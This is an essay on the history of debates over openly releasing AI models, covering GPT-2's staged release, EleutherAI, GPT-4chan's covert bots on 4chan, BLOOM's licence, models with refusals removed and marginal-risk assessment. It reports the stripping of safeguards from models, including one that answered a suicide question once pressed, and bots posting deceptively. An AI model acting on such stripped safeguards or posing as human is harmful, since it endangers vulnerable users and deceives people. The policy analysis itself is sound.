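Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. They had the model continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and showed them to readers. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. Because a person had chosen those samples, Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a script only screened out common faults. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed errors often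 explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist. The models produced propaganda fairly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but rarely mistook human writing for machine text, so it could still give reasonable grounds to suspect an account that posted a lot.

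OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If one post in a hundred on a website came from a machine, and the detector erred on 5% of posts of either kind, about five out of six posts it flagged would be written by people.

The company also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. Some users talked about exploiting GPT-2 for spam or phishing, mostly just after the press coverage in February, but they seemed to understand little of the technology and nobody posted working code. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that public forums reveal little about skilled criminals or intelligence services, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

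It isn't clear how far this evidence decided the outcome. In August OpenAI said the credibility results made it more cautious, but it still released a larger model. In November it gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. But it was comparing the full model with one it had released three months earlier. A developer who compares each stage only with the last can reach almost any level of risk in small steps. The nine-month staged release may also have been too short. Solaiman later wrote that staged releases have no standard timetable, and that serious research on social effects can take years.

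### Whether other laboratories waited

OpenAI could slow the spread of GPT-2 only if others able to build it also held back. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 kept their larger models private. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. They published the training code and the smaller versions, and sent the largest to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google. He thought releasing nothing was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no strong model to study.

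In August two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of the full-size GPT-2 that was nearly as good as the original. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, with more control over the style of the text. Neither group had consulted OpenAI's policy staff. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model away from malicious users for about four to seven months. By the end OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere, and Cameron admitted that this contributed to the final release.

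### The argument over the decision

Many academic researchers dismissed the announcement as publicity, but *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) took it more seriously. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He saw a benefit in the few months that others would need to build one. People who find a security flaw in software normally warn those affected before publishing the details, and he didn't want AI researchers to abandon that courtesy. But a foreign government that wants to sway an election can spend $100,000 far more easily than most of the people who would have to defend against it. Howard wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

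Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI*. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but Zhang argued, like the deepfake project's members, that knowing about a deceptive technology helps inoculate people against it. Stalin, for example, could erase his enemies from pictures because few viewers knew pictures could be altered. Zhang concluded that society should keep dangerous destructive technologies out of easy reach and publicise deceptive ones, though he would have accepted a short delay for GPT-2 if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

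His fellow Stanford researcher Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. Someone had flooded an American regulator with comments against net neutrality, and people noticed because the comments were nearly identical. A language model could write thousands of different ones. He also doubted that the public could adapt to fake text as it had to fake photographs, because people communicate mostly in words. Websites could demand proof of identity, or users could trust only people they knew, but either remedy would damage open, anonymous discussion.

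Zelikman weakened his case considerably by conceding that he expected a copy to be online within months, and that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could train their own. His remaining argument was close to Cameron's symbolic reason. He thought researchers should practice working out rules on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

### Two readings of a quiet outcome

Nobody found the wave of machine-written disinformation that OpenAI had feared. Critics can take this to mean the fear was mistaken. If GPT-2 had been very dangerous, withholding the full model until November would only have postponed the harm, and the copy from Brown had been online since August. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) pointed out that by 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for about $20. Much larger models were also freely available by then.

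Defenders can answer that OpenAI didn't know this in February 2019, and that finding out did little harm. A precaution isn't a mistake just because the danger never materializes. The delay mainly held back researchers like Zellers and hobbyists who might have built things with the full model, but it lasted nine months, and smaller versions were available throughout.

The outcome can't settle which side is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Both sides could also be right. The fear could have been exaggerated for this model and the precaution still reasonable, provided false alarms don't make people ignore later warnings.

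Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, came to something like this view. In the retrospective that Willison quotes, he compared himself to an investor who is right about where a market is going but wrong about when. Longer extracts in *gpt2 five years on* show that he now prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to a bet on one "very confident risk model", partly because he thinks governments rarely give back powers.

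### A student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using computers that Google lent him for free. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he told Shevlane.

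Clark called him the next day and described how Russia had used social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously after that but still leaned towards release. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little damage, but that it was important for a laboratory unsure about a model to be able to take its time without ridicule, because one day the model might be truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, as he didn't want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

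His copy was poor. On a test of predicting the last word of long passages, where a lower score is better, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He guessed in an addendum to his announcement that his model was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undercut his message.

The episode shows that a voluntary norm can work but is fragile. Two conversations persuaded a student who had asked for arguments. The students at Brown had emailed OpenAI's researchers for technical help and got no reply, and two months later they published.

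### EleutherAI and its case for release

A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. OpenAI had described this model, which was much larger than GPT-2, in a paper but let outsiders use it only through an API. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were programmers and hobbyists from outside academic AI research. The volunteers worked on donated computers and in a chat server open to anyone. They released GPT-Neo with up to 2.7 billion parameters, then GPT-J with 6 billion, and in 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B, at the time the largest English language model that anyone could download. They also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text that other developers later used.

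In a 2021 blog post, EleutherAI explained why it thought release was good for society. Its first reason was safety research: researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had not led to disaster, so EleutherAI felt confident that models of that scale could not end the world. It wanted to use the time before more dangerous models arrived to do this research.

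This is a good answer to worries like Alexander's about AI escaping control. It is a weaker answer to worries about misuse, because GPT-3's record came from a model that OpenAI ran and monitored on its own servers.

EleutherAI's second argument was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group said. The paper showed that a simple design kept improving as developers spent more on it, and companies in the United States, China and South Korea were soon building models of their own. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of people would cause more than 99% of the harm. Those people could pay for their own models, so secrecy would mostly hinder everyone else.

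EleutherAI's third argument was that secrecy does not provide security. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and said that hiding them would leave society just as easy to deceive. Troll farms were already cheap, and EleutherAI suspected that companies were selling restricted access and presenting it as a contribution to safety. OpenAI had partly conceded the point in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2 because motivated people could replicate it.

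Yet EleutherAI said it would withhold a model of a wholly new size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could predict its abilities. With this exception, one of the best-known builders of open models supported making release depend on risk. The group objected to withholding models of a familiar kind, but its rule would let a developer withhold the first model of a new scale until people understood it.

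The exception for a quadrillion-parameter model is hard to reconcile with the other two arguments. If announcing a model does nearly all the damage, and secrecy gives no security, that should be true at any size. Only the first argument, that people already had experience with models of GPT-3's size, explains why the huge model is different. Phang and colleagues raise a related worry about working in public. They could consider each major release carefully, but they could not give every conversation on a public server the same scrutiny.

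### How long secrecy delayed the copies

Whether EleutherAI was right that withholding is futile depends on how long it delays others. One researcher who later studied the spread of models like GPT-3 made informed guesses, with wide ranges, about how long OpenAI's secrecy had delayed its imitators. If OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would probably have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (plausibly one to six), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its own copy of GPT-3, about two weeks sooner. The researcher also estimated that the lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by about four more weeks.

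The estimates partly support EleutherAI. The technical settings that OpenAI published saved an imitator about 8% of the computing bill, or roughly $440,000, and took perhaps two weeks off the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. For a company like Meta, the secrecy about code hardly mattered. A developer that wants to stop others from copying a model would have to keep its methods and results secret, as Howard implied in 2019, because the hard part is usually showing that something is possible.

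People who couldn't train a model themselves had to wait much longer. OPT-175B, the first model of GPT-3's size whose weights outsiders could obtain, appeared in May 2022, about two years after GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B had come out that February but was only about a ninth of the size. Withholding weights therefore mainly hindered people outside rich organisations, including academics. Meta and the BLOOM community both gave this exclusion as a reason for building open models, so OpenAI's secrecy also prompted some of the releases that gave outsiders access.

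The value of a two-year delay depends on who does the harm. If EleutherAI's assumption about the most dangerous 1% is right, the delay is nearly worthless, but the group offered no data to support that assumption. The deepfake variants on Civitai suggest a different pattern for image models, where many people downloaded ready-made files that most of them probably could not have produced.

### What researchers thought should be public

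*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of AI researchers from September and October 2019, shortly before the last GPT-2 release. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. 59% agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of research before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly.

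The survey also asked how openly researchers should share various parts of their work, with answers ranging from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The share of respondents who chose the strictest answer was 84% for a general description of the methods and only 22% for the trained model. Most of the others still wanted to encourage sharing, and the exact figures deserve some caution because the response rate was 17%. But an absolute duty to publish models was clearly a minority view among these researchers. They felt much more strongly about publishing methods, which according to EleutherAI causes nearly all the damage. If laboratories may withhold a model but must explain how they made it, well-funded imitators still get much of what they need.

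On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and that he hoped to do so before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the *Musk v. Altman* case. Altman, who in 2015 had recommended openness as a protection against domination by one company, was now recommending it as a way to hinder competitors. OpenAI published no open-weight language model of this kind until 2025.

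## Whether a model's content can justify restricting it (2022–2023)

OpenAI worried about GPT-2 because it wrote more convincingly than earlier models. In June 2022, people who share models began to argue about a model that was no more capable than one anyone could already download. Critics wanted to restrict this model because of what it had learned to write.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" section of the anonymous message board 4chan. Many /pol/ users are openly racist, antisemitic and misogynist. Academic researchers had already published three and a half years of the section's posts as a dataset. It held 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), and 134.5 million posts, according to Mellor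 (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Kilcher called his model GPT-4chan and said it was good "in a terrible sense".

Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone. They wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. On one of those days, nine bots produced 15,000 posts, by his count more than a tenth of everything posted on the board. Some regulars suspected a government agent or a whole team. According to Mellor, they worked out that the posters were bots partly because the bots kept making empty posts, in imitation of people who post only a picture. After Kilcher withdrew the bots, users went on accusing each other of being machines.

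On 3 June he published a video about the project and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The model's documentation warned that it would very probably produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. He did not release the code for the bots, which he told The Verge was "engineering-wise the hard part" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile*, 2022).

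### From warnings to a block

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, opened a discussion called *Decision to Post* on the model's page. She said she could understand training and testing such a model, but she held Kilcher responsible for 30,000 unfiltered posts. She had given the demo harmless tweets to continue, and three of her four attempts produced something offensive or bizarre, including a conspiracy theory about Jews that followed from a sentence about climate change.

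Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected that anyone could download the model. Medical researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and she wanted the same for models that could do harm. Kilcher asked her for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" from his model that people could not also cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

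Hugging Face at first kept GPT-4chan up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he thought researchers could use the model to study the darker parts of the web, which already end up in other models' training data. As conditions for keeping it up, the video and documentation had to carry clear warnings, and the company switched off the box that let visitors try the model on its page. Commenters replied that downloads were the greater danger, because anyone with the files could generate thousands of abusive messages. They asked Hugging Face to take the model down until it could screen users. The company rushed to finish a gated-access feature it was already developing and applied it to the model. Soon afterwards it disabled downloads altogether.

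In a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher asked what he could do to get the model back. He was willing to accept any conditions, but he argued against banning all experiments with people and against defining misuse by the rules of whatever website a bot posted on. A member of staff explained that the company had wanted to support open research, avoid spreading racist and sexist material, and work things out with the developer. When time ran out to reach an agreement, the company put its concern about the material ahead of its support for open research. Hugging Face blocked the model "indefinitely" because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research. It also acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company weeks before the release, and that it should have asked him to wait.

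By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, as Andrey Kurenkov reported in The Gradient (2022), and several had put copies on other sites. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to the copies, but the block could hinder only casual users.

It's hard to know whether the block discouraged imitators. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray, a developer who later trained models on other parts of 4chan, wrote that for a long time nobody had made another serious attempt. That may be because few people wanted to. Hugging Face now hosts at least one successor with restricted access, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, which was trained on the same /pol/ posts. Its developers review each access request and forbid users to show its output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it. At one point, Hugging Face listed six downloads for the previous month.

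### Training, deploying and publishing

Kilcher trained a model, deployed it among people who didn't know about it, and published it. Critics often treated these three acts as one, but someone can approve of one and condemn another.

Few people objected to the training. Researchers can use machine-written hate speech to build better detectors, and Kurenkov lists four papers that used or trained models in this way, none of which released a model trained to produce it. Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kurenkov suspected that the older models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version because they had absorbed the misconceptions, and that further training on almost anything could make them forget some of these and bring their scores closer to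 chance. He thought that even random strings of characters would have worked better than 4chan. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) still credits Kilcher with a fair point about how poor the test is. The gain doesn't seem to be a general effect of training on 4chan posts, since frzr-labs found that Yotsuba scored almost eight points lower than the model it was based on.

The deployment drew the harshest criticism. Oakden-Rayner said no ethics board would approve an experiment that exposed people, many of them teenagers, to hateful posts without their knowledge. Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber playing "a prank", and that nobody on /pol/ was hurt because users there expect bots and foul language. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the posts could have pushed somebody "over the edge". Neither Kilcher nor Ring had evidence of how the posts affected readers, but the complaint about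 consent doesn't depend on it. That complaint also has no bearing on whether models should be released openly, because Kilcher could have run the same bots with a model he never published.

Kilcher's demand for a concrete harm concerned the publication. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the demand missed the point because the harm was "so obviously foreseeable". Kurenkov compared Kilcher to someone who publishes a kit for spreading malware and says a few days later that nobody has shown any damage. These are good answers to a demand for evidence of past harm. But on Twitter Kilcher had also asked for a harm, "even a likely one", that existing models could not cause. That demand is harder to meet, and it anticipates the idea of marginal risk, which was central to much of the later debate.

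Kurenkov argued that the model, the server code and the video spared an imitator several steps, and that GPT-4chan needed no further work to make it abusive. Kilcher granted that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. An imitator still had to write the bots and get past the logins that most websites require, and Kilcher said the model was hard to steer towards a chosen target. He was probably right that publication added little danger, since GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public. But it also added little benefit, because a research group could have used them to train its own copy. Kilcher could also have sent the model to researchers on request, as he offered to do with his records of the bots' conversations. Since the danger and the benefit were both small, the decision whether to restrict the model depends mostly on which side should bear the burden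 of proof.

The dataset of /pol/ posts stayed online throughout. If hateful content were enough to justify a restriction, the dataset should have been restricted too. But the dataset contains old posts, whereas GPT-4chan can write new ones in reply to anything, as fast as a computer can run it. So the critics' case rested on what people could do with the model, and its content strongly suggested what that was.

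### The condemnation letter

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement headed "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but condemned Kilcher for using his model to post deceptively on 4chan.

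Even careful readers were imprecise about what the statement condemned. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reported that the signatories condemned the model's "creation", and Vee describes the statement as censuring its "release". But someone could have signed it and still thought that Kilcher was right to put the model on Hugging Face.

Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed unrestricted deployment of the model but disliked the letter. He said that condemning "a single independent researcher" looked like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Vee asks who else deserved censure, mentioning the people who collected the 4chan posts, OpenAI for developing powerful language models, and Hugging Face. But most of them had supplied general resources, and only Kilcher decided to use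 those resources to deceive people.

Vee also doubts that the "AI community" the signatories spoke for exists, which is more awkward for them than her other question. A few hundred researchers with good jobs were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of hobbyists who had never agreed to their rules. Kilcher worked outside any university, so no ethics board had authority over him, but Hugging Face could take down his files. A developer can also write conditions into a model's licence to influence what strangers do with it.

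### BLOOM's licence

In 2022 the research community BigScience released its model BLOOM under a new kind of licence, the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). BigScience's members wanted outsiders to have the model but worried that it could be used to hurt people. Until then, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers who feared misuse had almost no option except to close access. The licence's preamble says that it aims for a balance between open and responsible development.

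BigScience based the licence's list of forbidden uses on those that BLOOM's documentation ruled out, the views of participants from several disciplines, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also reports. Licences of this family typically prohibit uses such as surveillance, weapons development and misinformation. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) argue that such a licence works best alongside a statement of the project's values and good technical documentation. Ethical charters tend to name principles without saying how to apply them, and a licence can turn some of those principles into obligations.

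The restrictions also bind people who never deal with BigScience, because anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, has to pass on the same prohibitions. Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that the definition of a derivative deals with fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The program code stays under an ordinary open-source licence, so the prohibitions cover only the model. A related licence for image generators, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, lets people release altered versions on different terms if they keep at least the original restrictions. The GPL uses a similar requirement to keep software free.

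BLOOM's licence fails the Open Source Definition because forbidding even one use breaks the definition's rule on fields of use. Supporters of Freedom 0 consider that reason enough to reject such licences. But BigScience was comparing its licence with closed access, and by that standard it gave outsiders a great deal of freedom.

Many models now carry such terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined the licences of more than 170,000 models and found that these clauses were becoming more common. By 2025, RAIL licences covered 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). These shares don't show how many developers chose their licence deliberately. The terms pass from one model to the next, so many people probably use a RAIL licence only because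 the model they started from had one.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* compares 25 standard clauses with those in several popular licences and finds that developers have added, dropped and rewritten clauses. A user who combines models may therefore have to work out whether two differently worded bans forbid the same thing. Stallman predicted a similar problem for ordinary software. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* recommends standard clauses, with room for variation in fields such as medicine.

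### Enforcing the restrictions

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licences of this kind, warned that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced." It gives the example of a large corporation that breaks the terms of a model shared by a single developer with little money. Many such developers are volunteers, for whom each enforcement case would mean extra work.

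It is unclear whether anyone has enforced a use restriction on an AI model in court. A developer would first have to discover a breach on somebody's private machine, and in 2025 researchers were still calling for tools to track whether users respect the terms. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the licence binds somebody who may have received the files third-hand, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. As with the Hippocratic License, the terms may still deter companies with lawyers, but they are unlikely to deter people who want to use GPT-4chan for harassment.

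Hugging Face had rejected a licence for GPT-4chan because no licence would ensure that the model was used for research. Yet the company hosts BLOOM, whose licence can't ensure good behaviour either, and its staff have written in favour of such licences. The two decisions are consistent if some models need stronger barriers than others. GPT-4chan did little except imitate /pol/, whereas most people who download BLOOM want it for ordinary language tasks, so a weak barrier against the rest may be enough for BLOOM.

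### The case for models that never refuse

By 2023 many openly shared chat models declined certain requests because their developers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, published altered versions that complied far more readily, and defended them in a May 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. He agreed that a popular public chatbot should decline to explain how to make bombs, but objected to building that decision into models that people run for themselves.

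Hartford's best-known argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He reasons that his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so a program on his own machine shouldn't argue with him. This is persuasive for someone who alters a private copy, but Hartford also published his models. Neither owning a computer nor Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, settles what one may distribute to others.

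In a follow-up post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate an attack on his essay and then a defence. The attack was that a toaster cannot affect society in the way an AI model can. The defence was that cars are dangerous too, and that governments let people drive and punish those who break the rules. Hartford declared that both sides had some validity but that his was "of course, correct". The comparison with cars may not help him much, because most governments also require drivers to pass a test and register their cars, which is closer to gated access than to unconditional release.

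Hartford's second argument was that ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserved models of their own. It is reasonable to complain that a few companies decide what millions of people may ask. But this supports a variety of models with different rules, and people who disagree about politics or religion mostly agree that strangers shouldn't get help building a bomb. The argument also extends to extremist groups, which under the GPT-4 defence would be a matter for the police.

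Removing a model's refusals also does not make it neutral. A reader of Hartford's post asked how he could recognise biased answers without introducing a bias of his own. For *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, a 404 Media reporter asked two of Hartford's models about race and intelligence. One answer was that the supposed link was unscientific, and the other was that there was "some evidence" for it.

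His third argument, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, is harder to dismiss. Novelists need villains, adults may want erotic fiction, and curiosity about how a bomb works isn't a crime. Still, a novelist can write a convincing poisoner without a working recipe for poison. A developer could relax the rules on fiction while still keeping a model from giving dangerous instructions, though the line may be hard to draw in practice.

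Hartford argued that alignment, by which he meant a model's built-in rules of conduct, should be a separate layer that people add as they wish to a model without refusals. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media. He wanted the service provider to choose the rules, so that Catholic charities and Planned Parenthood could each have a suitable assistant. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind one of his models.

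This is a sensible division of labour for an organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, but it fails when someone runs a model alone at home, because only the user could add the layer. When the reporter asked one of Hartford's models about suicide on a local machine, it first gave a warning and a crisis line number, but it answered when the reporter insisted. Hartford accepts this consequence and tells readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with the models, as they are with a knife. Like the deepfake volunteers' comparison with paint, this argument assigns blame afterwards but does nothing to help the person harmed.

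### Thousands of such models

By May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed with one recent technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The count leaves out models altered in other ways, can include many versions of one popular model, and doesn't measure how many people use the models. Making one used to take an expert but now takes little skill. That weakens the hope some of the deepfake volunteers had that technical difficulty would keep out most people with bad intentions.

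The evidence about what people do with these models is mostly anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum advised somebody planning scam calls to remove a model's safeguards. The models can also serve legitimate purposes, such as helping security researchers study attacks and police simulate terrorist plots.

The developer of a popular tool for making altered models told NPR that an AI model is an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, has watched altered models respond to talk of a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which a search engine doesn't do. He fears the effect on a person who has nobody else to talk to.

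Hosting sites can remove such models, though the developer is already working to keep his tool available if they do. Removed models may also reappear on other sites, as deepfake models did. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Civitai had hosted far more, so users may not have moved most of them, although the two sites' counts may cover different files.

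The tool's developer also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. He has a point that restrictions can be unequal, since a company that trains a model can let its own staff use it without the safeguards that customers face. But removing the refusals from a model on a laptop doesn't give the user that company's computing power or the stronger models it hasn't released.

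## Measuring risk against what is already available (2023–2024)

People had objected to GPT-4chan because of what it wrote, but in 2023 they worried about what LLaMA, a new family of language models, might be able to do. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA on 24 February, published the code, and let researchers and officials apply for the weights. On 3 March somebody leaked the weights to the public. Meta at first tried to stop the copies from spreading, but on 18 July it openly published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, according to the chronology in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026).

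After the leak, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question how the company had released such a capable model. Anyone could judge GPT-4chan by reading its posts, but judging whether a general model would help a stranger attack a power grid is much harder, because that depends on what the stranger already knows and what else is available to them.

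### The case for holding some models back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published in 2023, argues for restricting the release of models based on their capability. By "highly capable" they mean general-purpose models that perform a broad range of mental tasks about as well as a person, or better. They worry mainly about extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or disruption to the basic functions of society, such as a model helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet highly capable, so their argument was about models they expected soon.

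Supporters of openness often point out that published software tends to be safer, because many people look for flaws and users install the corrections. Seger and colleagues agree that this has worked for ordinary software but give four reasons why it may not work for highly capable models:

- Attackers can disable a model's safeguards and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it.
- Access to the weights shows attackers weaknesses that they could not easily have found otherwise.
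- Finding a safety flaw in a model takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple way to fix it.
- Nobody can make sure that people who have built on a model adopt the corrected version, and a malicious user has a good reason not to.

The ability to disable safeguards matters most for deliberate misuse, while the difficulty of repair matters more for accidents, such as when a fault in one popular model spreads to hundreds of products.

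Seger and colleagues argue that a model that is too risky to publish at first could become safe to publish once society is better prepared. Until then, they propose staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and more public involvement in decisions about AI. They admit that these substitutes have shortcomings. For instance, an auditor who depends on a company for access is in a weaker position than one who can download the model. They also want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, possibly through liability law, licences or fines.

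### The case against restriction

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai didn't know in 2019 whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2, but by July 2023 he had made up his mind. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a proposal to license the developers of the most advanced models. He argues that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people won't use it for harm. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot.

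The staff of a few companies would then have the full model, and everyone else a limited version. Howard argues that people with the full model could also use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. He concludes that licensing is a mistake however powerful AI turns out to be. If it is as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, he thinks this lead could make a few groups stronger than any state, and if it is less powerful, ordinary laws against misuse should be enough.

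Howard also expects restrictions to fail. Weights are files that people can steal or obtain through bribery or blackmail, and a large company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million. The strongest AI would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. To enforce the restrictions, governments would have to monitor personal computers, since volunteers can connect their machines and train a model together. He would prefer to regulate risky uses of AI and to protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

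Howard's argument about power is serious, and an assessment that counts only misuse leaves it out. But it depends heavily on the word "guarantee". A restriction can be worthwhile if it stops most amateurs, even if it doesn't stop governments. Howard says that securing every DNA printer would be "a big job", and a developer who publishes a dangerous model before that job is finished can't take it back. His proposal could therefore also support a delay.

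Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness that October. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites it among works arguing that widely available weights could improve research, competition and transparency. The two sides still needed a way to estimate the possible harm so they could weigh it against such benefits.

### Harm with the release minus harm without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024, proposed a method. Its 25 authors, led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, included academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative. They argued that the relevant quantity is *marginal risk*, which one can write as a subtraction:

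marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that email scammers steal $100 million a year and would steal $103 million if a certain model were published. The marginal risk of publishing it is $3 million a year. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be very large.

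How much risk an open release adds depends on what would be available without it. An assessor can compare the open model with a search engine, a rival's closed model, or the same model offered through an API. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed alternative is safe, since people also get around the safeguards of closed models.

They divided an assessment into six steps, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats, and used them to examine seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. One was a 2023 study by Julian Hazell on spear phishing, in which scammers send emails tailored to each victim.

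| Step | What an assessor of spear phishing would ask | What Hazell's study covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who sends the emails, how, and with what resources? | Fully: low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a model |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm do these scams do already? | Partly: examples of successful scams, but not their overall effect |
| 3. Existing defences | How many emails do filters and operating systems stop? | Not adequately: some defences, with little on how well they work |
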